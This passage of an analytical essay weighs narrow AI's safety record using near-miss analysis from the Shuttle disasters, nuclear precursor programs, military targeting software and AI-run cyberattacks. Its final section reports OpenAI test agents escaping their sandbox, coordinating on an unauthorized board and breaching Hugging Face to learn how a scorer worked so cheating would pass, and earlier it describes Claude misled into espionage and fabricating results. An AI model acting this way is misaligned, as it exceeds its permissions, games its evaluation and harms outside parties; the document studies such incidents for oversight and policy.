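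Courts have begun to consider individual cases. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a US federal appeals court let a mother sue over a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after imitating the choking game shown in it. The court held that the federal law protecting websites from liability for users' posts did not cover TikTok's own recommendations. It did not decide whether the recommendation caused the girl's death.

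Causation is even harder to establish for an effect like depression across a whole population. Because the evidence is disputed, a defender of premise 2 can reasonably decline to count recommendation algorithms as a catastrophe. For the same reason, the algorithms' years of operation should not count as part of a clean record.

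## The Space Shuttle and the Davis-Besse reactor: near misses ignored and near misses counted

NASA's Space Shuttle returned safely from its first 24 flights. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the orbiter Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven astronauts died. After 14 of the 24 earlier flights, engineers had found damage, soot or signs of heat on the rubber seals in the boosters.

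The argument from narrow AI's record resembles an inference NASA made about the Space Shuttle, that because past flights had returned safely, future flights would too. Investigators later documented how that inference went wrong. American nuclear regulators avoid the mistake by counting each near miss as a fraction of an accident and adding up the fractions.

### How damaged seals became acceptable

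Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not expect hot gas to reach either ring. But in a 1977 test the joint bent open under pressure instead of closing, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the test pointed to a serious problem, and NASA kept the design. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that both organizations then raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

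On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the O-ring seals to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA did not consider the damage in its reviews before the third flight. Inspectors found damage or signs of heat after two of the first nine flights, but after 12 of the next 15. A change to a safety check was probably one reason for the increase. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to test the seals for leaks, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded them from hot gas.

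By 1984 Thiokol was justifying flights with a calculation that erosion would reach at most 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held. In April 1985 gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, although a newer model had predicted at most 0.070. That ring failed to seal, but the backup ring held. NASA imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further flights until the problem was under control, but then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA had conceded in 1982 that the backup rings between segments might not work once a joint had bent, but managers kept treating them as a second line of defense.

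The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this process the normalization of deviance: repeated departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has gone badly wrong. In her account, everyone at NASA knew about the problem and nobody hid it. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, which convinced engineers that their latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage occurred in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted.

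Each safe return reinforced the belief that the problem was harmless. NASA compared new damage with the damage it had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed none. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

The flights that returned undamaged held a warning, but only when compared with the damaged ones. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights, a Shuttle took off with its booster joints at 53°F, and gas got past a first O-ring and reached the second. A year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, engineers worried about a forecast of even colder weather. Managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights that had returned with damage, and saw no pattern.

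Across all 24 flights, the joints between segments showed damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be under 1 in 250. The joints were at 31°F when Challenger took off.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

On 1 February 2003 a second orbiter, Columbia, broke up during re-entry, killing seven more astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken open the front of the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the Shuttle's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. But debris had struck the Shuttle on every flight, and after the first, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles.

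Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a block near where the orbiter was attached to the tank. Usable pictures of the ramp exist for 72 of the first 113 Shuttle flights, and they show missing foam on seven, including Columbia's last. NASA noticed only four of the first six losses at the time. It came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because they usually meant replacing a few more tiles before the next launch.

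In October 2002 a piece of foam of about 240 cubic inches hit a booster and left a dent three inches deep. After each earlier foam loss that it knew of, NASA had recorded a formal anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next flight. This time managers rejected advice to record one. They asked the engineers responsible for the tank to find the cause, but postponed the deadline until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last flight.

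NASA made many changes after Challenger, including better tracking of anomalies, but they did not prevent a second case of the same kind with Columbia. Before Challenger, booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos, one of which began with "HELP!" The second case was worse in that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar trail of growing concern about foam.

Vaughan's explanation fits both accidents, but the board's agreement with her is not independent support. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, notes that she wrote most of the board's chapter comparing them. Hindsight is also a risk, because every Shuttle flight produced many anomalies and investigators trace the history of the ones that ended in disaster. NASA did ground the Shuttle, sometimes for months, over faults it considered obvious threats, such as cracked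 fuel ducts. But its staff misjudged which faults were dangerous, in large part because earlier flights had returned safely.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

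Past experience with solid-fuel rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

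The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, or about one every 68 flights. The next table shows how well the first 24 flights, and then the whole record, could separate the competing estimates. For simplicity, it is calculated as if the risk were the same on every flight, although NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986.

| True chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
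|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 97% |

Twenty-four safe flights were likely under either estimate, so they could not settle the disagreement. The engineers' estimate was closer to the eventual record because they drew on other evidence, including problems on flights that had returned safely. Feynman wrote that if the true risk is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will reveal it through near failures.

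Feynman also objected to how NASA used its near failures. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge meant to carry a certain load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

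Feynman likened the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. The Columbia board considers the comparison unfair, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death is possible, whereas NASA's managers believed each launch was safe. The board is probably right about what the managers thought, but Feynman's point about the evidence still holds, because a sincere belief in safety doesn't make a safe return more informative.

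### How people react to near misses

NASA's budget and launch schedule gave its managers reasons to play down bad news. Experiments suggest that people misread near misses even without such pressure. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that people judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that only luck kept from failing, and they tended to treat the near miss as a success.

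In another experiment, all participants saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group then made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and they think near misses lower the felt risk without changing the calculated risk.

Feeling somewhat safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a certain fault occurs on 1 flight in 100, and considers it equally likely that the fault destroys the vehicle half the time or a tenth of the time. The chance of a loss once the fault occurs is then 30%, and the overall risk is 0.3% per flight. If the fault occurs and the vehicle survives, the engineer should think the fault somewhat less deadly, and lower the 30% to about 24%. But if the engineer now also concludes that the fault occurs on 1 flight in 10, the overall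 risk is 2.4%, eight times the earlier figure. Someone who considers only the survival will wrongly conclude that the overall risk has fallen.

Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about hazards such as hurricanes and offshore drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. These choices were hypothetical, with no budget or launch date at stake, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in a real organization. But they suggest that the wording of an incident report can matter, such as whether an engineer writes "the backup ring held" or "one ring was left between the crew and an explosion" about the same flight.

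### How nuclear regulators count near misses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, set up a program in 1979 to calculate how close each near miss came to an accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the process, which starts with the event reports that plant operators must file by law. Staff screen every report and analyze the ones that might matter.

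For each of those, analysts use a computer model of the plant that includes each safeguard and its chance of failing. They mark as failed whatever failed in the event, leave the other safeguards at their usual reliability, and calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged. If the event was a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the chance of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken but had not yet been needed, the result is the increase in that chance over the time it was broken. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

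The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had one of the most serious near misses. In February 2002 its operator inspected the metal tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel and found that three were leaking. During repairs one tube came loose because leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel lid around it. Only the lid's thin stainless-steel lining still held back the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The tube had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

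The operator found two more faults that year. After a large leak, emergency pumps first inject water from a tank and then recirculate the water that collects in a sump at the bottom of the building. At Davis-Besse, flaking paint and other debris could have blocked the sump's screen. Debris that got through could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates the combined risk from all three faults in the year before the discovery. For the most important sequence of failures, the calculation runs as follows:

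1. The chance that the lid would break open and cause a large leak was 3%. In a sound plant it is about 5 in a million.
2. The chance that debris would then have starved the sump of water was 20%.
3. The chance that the pumps would have failed as a result was 80%, because pumps sometimes keep working with less water than they are supposed to have.

Multiplying these gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, or about 5 in 1,000. Smaller leaks and other failures bring the total to 6 in 1,000. This total is the added chance of core damage, not of a radiation release, because the concrete building around the reactor was intact.

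NRC staff had earlier rated the three faults separately and found much lower risks. The combined figure is higher because the corroded lid made the plant more likely to need its emergency cooling while that cooling was defective. NRC (2004), a summary of the preliminary analysis, counts 18 significant precursors since 1979. Only four, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, had a higher estimated risk than this one.

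A program like this can only analyze what people notice and report. Rust and boric acid from the coolant were visible on the lid during refueling in 2000, but no one found the cavity until two years later. The NRC finished its analysis three years after that, so its estimate helped show how serious the event had been but did not protect Davis-Besse.

### A rate from five near misses

Analysts can also add up conditional probabilities to estimate how often accidents will happen. An NRC report on events in 1980 and 1981 used precursors this way to estimate the industry's rate of severe core damage.

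Suppose that a group of narrow AI systems has run for a combined 100 system-years without an accident, but with five near misses. Analysts study each one and estimate the chance that it would have ended in an accident at 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01. The estimated rate is:

(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01) ÷ 100 = 0.41 ÷ 100, or about 0.4% a year for each system

By the rule of three, zero accidents in 100 system-years shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. The two results are compatible, but the near misses give an estimate of the rate, not just an upper limit. They also show that the clean record depended partly on luck. The chance that none of the five near misses would end in an accident was 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 64%, so about one time in three the same systems would have had at least one accident.

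Near misses can also distinguish between systems with the same number of accidents. A second group with 100 clean system-years and one near miss, rated at 0.01, would have an estimated rate of 0.01% a year, about a fortieth of the first group's. A regulator who counted only accidents would treat the two groups alike.

But the estimate is fragile. The first two near misses account for almost three quarters of the total, and without the most serious one the rate would be 0.21%. If companies reported only half of their near misses, and those were typical of the rest, the true rate would be about twice the estimate. The second group might also look safer only because nobody there was recording near misses.

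### What AI companies have to report

To do this for narrow AI, analysts would need reports of near misses, a measure of exposure, and models of the safeguards that remained. For a trading program, such a model would list the order limits, the exchange's automatic pauses and the staff who could disconnect the program, and give the chance that each would fail.

Exposure has to include the chance that someone would have noticed an incident. NASA had usable pictures of the bipod ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30. That difference may help explain why five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp happened on Columbia, a pattern that at first looked like a fault in that orbiter or its preparation. An AI company that monitors its systems closely may likewise report more incidents than a careless competitor.

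Reporting duties in 2026 cover only some narrow AI systems, and most of these duties concern harm that has already happened. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, but they generally don't have to report a dangerous maneuver that ends without a crash. Makers of medical devices, including AI software that qualifies as a device, must report even a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

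California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include near misses in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The law does not apply to narrow hacking or trading systems, however capable. The EU's AI Act also provides for reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, which can be narrow, but its main rules for those systems do not apply yet.

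Public databases fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm from AI, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage. Both depend heavily on what journalists learn about, so they contain few near misses that companies never made public. They also don't count the systems that ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

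Companies have a reason not to record their near misses, since the families of later victims could use the records as evidence of carelessness. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Legislators could make near-miss reports a condition of a safe harbor for narrow AI, so that companies would get milder liability in return for the evidence needed to check whether they deserve it. Legislators would then have to decide whether victims may use the reports in court. Allowing this would discourage reporting, but forbidding it would make fault even harder to prove.

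### When the probabilities are guesses

The NRC has decades of data about pumps and valves. For a new kind of AI system, nobody knows the chance that a supervisor would have caught a particular mistake, so the conditional probabilities may be little better than guesses. Even the nuclear figures are partly guesswork. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to ask experts how fast the cavity might have grown, and changing one major assumption at a time gave preliminary results from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. In *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, a letter about a 1993 event, the NRC acknowledged that its models left out some safety equipment and procedures that plants had recently added.

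How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. If all five probabilities in the invented example could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true rate lies between about 0.14% and 1.2% a year, which is still more informative than "below 3%". If they could be wrong by a factor of ten, the upper end is around 3%, and the analysts have learned little more about the worst case than they would have by counting accidents.

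Guesses are also open to wishful thinking, especially when the company making them benefits from a low number. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

A company could measure some of these probabilities by planting harmless errors in a system's output, without telling the staff who supervise it, and counting how many they miss. If they miss 5 out of 20, their failure rate is about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%. That range is wide, but the company would learn more about how reliably its staff catch errors from a few weeks of such drills than from years in which nothing happened to test them.

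Drills and near misses are less useful for failures that give no warning. A fault that goes straight to an accident never appears in the sum, so the estimated rate will be too low if such faults are common. The same is true of near misses that people fail to recognize. NASA's engineers could measure the damage to a burned O-ring. But the supervisors of a superhuman narrow system may see an action they don't understand, followed by a good result, and be unable to tell whether it was skill or a narrow escape.

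## Autonomous drones and targeting software since 2022

Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, armies have used narrow software in far more attacks. Some of it steers drones in the last seconds before impact. Other programs search through intelligence and propose people or buildings to bomb. Israel has used such programs in Gaza, and the United States has used them in Iran.

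Nobody has confirmed a case in which such a system ran out of control. This adds only limited support to the argument from the record, because people still approved most of these attacks, and many of the deaths came from software that worked as designed.

### Drones that lose contact with their operators

Many drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters packed with explosives, which an operator flies using video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the radio link before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen, and the software follows it in the camera image and steers toward it, even if the radio link fails. The newsletter Trench Art reports that quadcopters began to get terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the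 software typically takes over for the final several hundred meters.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, studied these drones for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She found that they often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). At the midpoints of those ranges, the share of drones that succeed rises from about 12% to 67%, so an army could hit more than five times as many targets with the same number of drones. Modest capability was therefore one of the things that limited the harm until recently.

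These drones are not autonomous systems as defined here, because a person approves each target. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that they still generally needed an operator to identify targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that CSIS has concluded that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself. The same article reports more than 22,000 missions by unmanned systems in the first three months of 2026, but people may have steered many of those machines remotely.

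However, the operator's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because nobody can withdraw it once the drone loses its link to the operator. If a family then walks up to the truck the operator locked on to, the drone will continue its attack.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed June 2026 report of a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which drones switched to "Terminator mode" supposedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Ukrainian intelligence says that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can search for and select targets, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026). Ukraine has an interest in making that claim, though it may still be true. One Ukrainian developer told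 Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that what exists now is "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

There is even less public evidence about interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. The weekly digest *Drone Conflict Assessment* (robotics.press, 2026) reported that Ukraine had put Dutch target-tracking software on interceptors used against Russia's Shahed attack drones. A mistake will usually destroy an uncrewed machine, unless the interceptor attacks a crewed aircraft, as the Patriots did.

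### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's targeting software reportedly has a much larger effect on who is killed. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender recommends people to target. A former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, adds that the software's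 data included some civil defense workers.

The officers believed that about 90% of the people Lavender marked were militants. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The army reportedly knew the error rate when it gave officers sweeping approval to use the list.

Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Another said officers had checked more carefully at first, Common Dreams reported.

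The Israeli army disputed this, saying that computer-generated information was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. The army described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists.

Both sides therefore agree that the software exists and that a person was involved in each strike. The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds still depend on the accounts of unnamed officers. The officers could be exaggerating, though they were describing their own conduct, and the army has not published figures that could be used to check their claims.

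### What a 20-second approval can catch

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. It matters more which mistakes the officer could notice in 20 seconds.

Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only whether the target is male removes the five women. That leaves 95 mistakes among 995 targets, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. An officer who read the underlying intelligence and caught half the mistakes would cut the error rate to about 5%.

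On these numbers, the brief human approval guards against one rare kind of error and hardly any other. A short final check can be reasonable if someone else has already studied the case carefully, but the army reportedly did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

Whether Lavender belongs in the record depends on whether a 20-second human approval makes it non-autonomous. Formally, Lavender was not autonomous, because a person approved every strike. Hawley's point about Patriot crews, that a poorly prepared supervisor leaves a system automatic in practice, suggests counting it anyway. But if Lavender is excluded because of the approval, the many uneventful uses of similar software must be excluded too.

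The choice also affects premise 2. A strike on one house may not kill 50 people, which is SB 53's threshold. But if all the wrong names produced by one scoring method count as a single incident, as Robodebt's false debts might, the deaths of 50 of the 3,700 people, or 1.4%, would reach the threshold.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though some other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

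The US military had used Palantir's Maven Smart System software to help select targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven recommended it as one of the first day's targets. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports this account, notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

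An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main target database. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's findings, says that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

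CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, which staff ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials also blamed people.

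According to all these accounts, the record was out of date and nobody corrected it in time. More time alone might not have helped, because an officer who studied the database entry for an hour would still have seen the wrong label. A useful check required independent information, such as recent satellite images, which showed the walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound.

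According to ProPublica, Central Command cut its team for preventing civilian deaths from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. None of these specialists assessed the school before the strike. Maven had reduced the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. By one account, in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets.

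The death toll was about three times SB 53's threshold, but Minab is a weak counterexample to premise 2 because a person apparently made the final decision, and a system that includes a general-purpose language model is not clearly narrow. The case is more relevant to liability. A company selling narrow software to hospitals or banks could say, as Palantir did, that the customer supplied bad data, and the customer could say that it had trusted the software. Under fault-based liability, the victim would have to find out which of them was careless.

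### Deaths from weapons that work as intended

A defender of the safe harbor could object that deaths in war are not evidence about safety. A drone that kills the soldier its operator selected has worked as intended, and counting every such death in a safety record would make accurate weapons look more dangerous than defective ones.

This is right about malfunctions, since Ukraine's casualty figures don't show how often terminal guidance fails. But premise 3 also covers intended harm, as it did with the worms. A program that only ranks people can contribute to thousands of deaths if an army acts on its rankings.

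Much of the harm in Gaza also came from strikes that were neither malfunctions nor successes. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family. If an army carried out 1,000 such strikes, hit the wrong man in 10% of them, and killed an average of three bystanders per strike, the software's errors would account for 100 deaths and the decision to bomb homes for 3,000. Perfect identification would save the 100 misidentified men but not the 2,700 bystanders killed in the other 900 strikes.

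An incident database built to record malfunctions might include none of these deaths, because Lavender's users had accepted its error rate. A regulator who saw only that database could conclude that the system was safe. Malfunction records miss less of the harm from civilian products, because few of those are designed to kill, but a firm can also accept a known error rate when the errors harm other people.

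### What secrecy hides

Outsiders learn about wartime failures late, if at all. The report about Chasiv Yar appeared roughly two years after the supposed test. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings on Minab in April 2026, but Congress had not received them four months after the strike, according to Egypt Independent (2026). The Pentagon had still not published them in late October. Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) noted that Iran's internet shutdown made independent checks harder.

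Secrecy hides small failures much better than large ones. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), the research group Airwars describes how it publicly recorded the names and ages of the people killed in Minab without the Pentagon's help. A failure that killed thousands would be hard to conceal for long, but a drone that attacked the wrong trench, or one that an operator stopped just in time, could easily stay secret. If outsiders hear about one such failure in four, there is a 42% chance that they will hear about none of three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

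The public record can therefore support the claim that no targeting system has caused a civilization-level disaster, but not an estimate of how often these systems fail. Near misses would be the most useful evidence for that estimate, and they are also the events armies can most easily keep secret.

### Munitions, range and commanders' choices

Exposure has grown, but by how much depends on the unit. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers its last 500 meters in 18 seconds, so a million such attacks would add up to 5,000 hours of flight under software control, or a little over half a system-year. Counting them as a million separate trials makes more sense when the risk is a mistake in following a target. But those trials provide almost no evidence about the risk of a system running out of control over hours or days, because each one ends in seconds.

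These drones are also destroyed when they attack. A small quadcopter carries at most a few kilograms of explosive and can fly for less than an hour, so one that attacks the wrong target will usually kill only people close by. Someone has to launch each drone, so a shared fault in the guidance software could affect thousands of them, but only those already launched.

Lavender had no physical limits of this kind, since adding a name to a list takes almost no effort. The number of bombs limited how many of its suggestions the army could act on, and commanders decided how many civilians they were willing to kill. They could change that number within a day without anyone altering the software.

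No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, and that the 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028.

These limits have little to do with the AI being narrow, and armies are already loosening some of them. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, Russia's new cruise missiles can select targets hundreds of kilometers from the person who launched them and carry warheads far larger than a quadcopter could lift.

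## Cyberattacks run largely by AI, 2025 and 2026

AI agents can look for another way into a network when the first one fails, which WannaCry and NotPetya could not do. Agents are copies of a language model that work through many steps of a task, using software tools and adjusting to what they find. In 2025 a group of spies used agents to attack about 30 organizations. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, although nobody had told them to.

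The companies involved reported stolen data and passwords, but no damage comparable to that of the two worms. Both operations used general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether they belong in a record of narrow systems.

### Thirty targets in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that relied on Claude, and it disclosed the campaign in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

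Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and misled Claude about its purpose. They decided when to move from examining a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the target's systems, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could run about 25 such attacks at once.

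Claude therefore acted autonomously between these decisions, but not over the whole campaign. The people giving the approvals wanted the attacks to succeed, so the approvals did not protect the victims.

Claude's mistakes were more of an obstacle. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. This is a limit of capability that better models may remove.

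Anthropic banned the group's accounts over ten days as it identified them, and notified victims. It could do this because the group used Claude through Anthropic's service. Spies who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers would have no supplier monitoring them. This account of the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see only how the group used Claude and which argues in the same report that defenders need Claude too.

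### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 incident began while OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure its models' abilities. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, and some safeguards were turned off. The 898 exercises were very hard, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Most of the agents that caused the incident were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

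According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet on 8 July and over the next few days broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

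The agents could already produce the answers to the exercises. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out suspicious events. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had broken in. AI also helped its staff analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker,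 so the staff used a freely downloadable model.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert showed agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
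| 5 July | After an outage, they found that agents had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day they asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | They began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They told Hugging Face and blocked the exercises entirely |

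Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The leaders who responded on 5 July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. The Lion Air crew that took off from Jakarta in 2018 was in a similar position, because the previous crew had left the most important information out of its log.

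OpenAI could end the incident because the agents ran on its own computers. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The agents' purpose also limited the harm. They had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, and an attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage with that access. OpenAI fairly calls this near miss a "warning shot".

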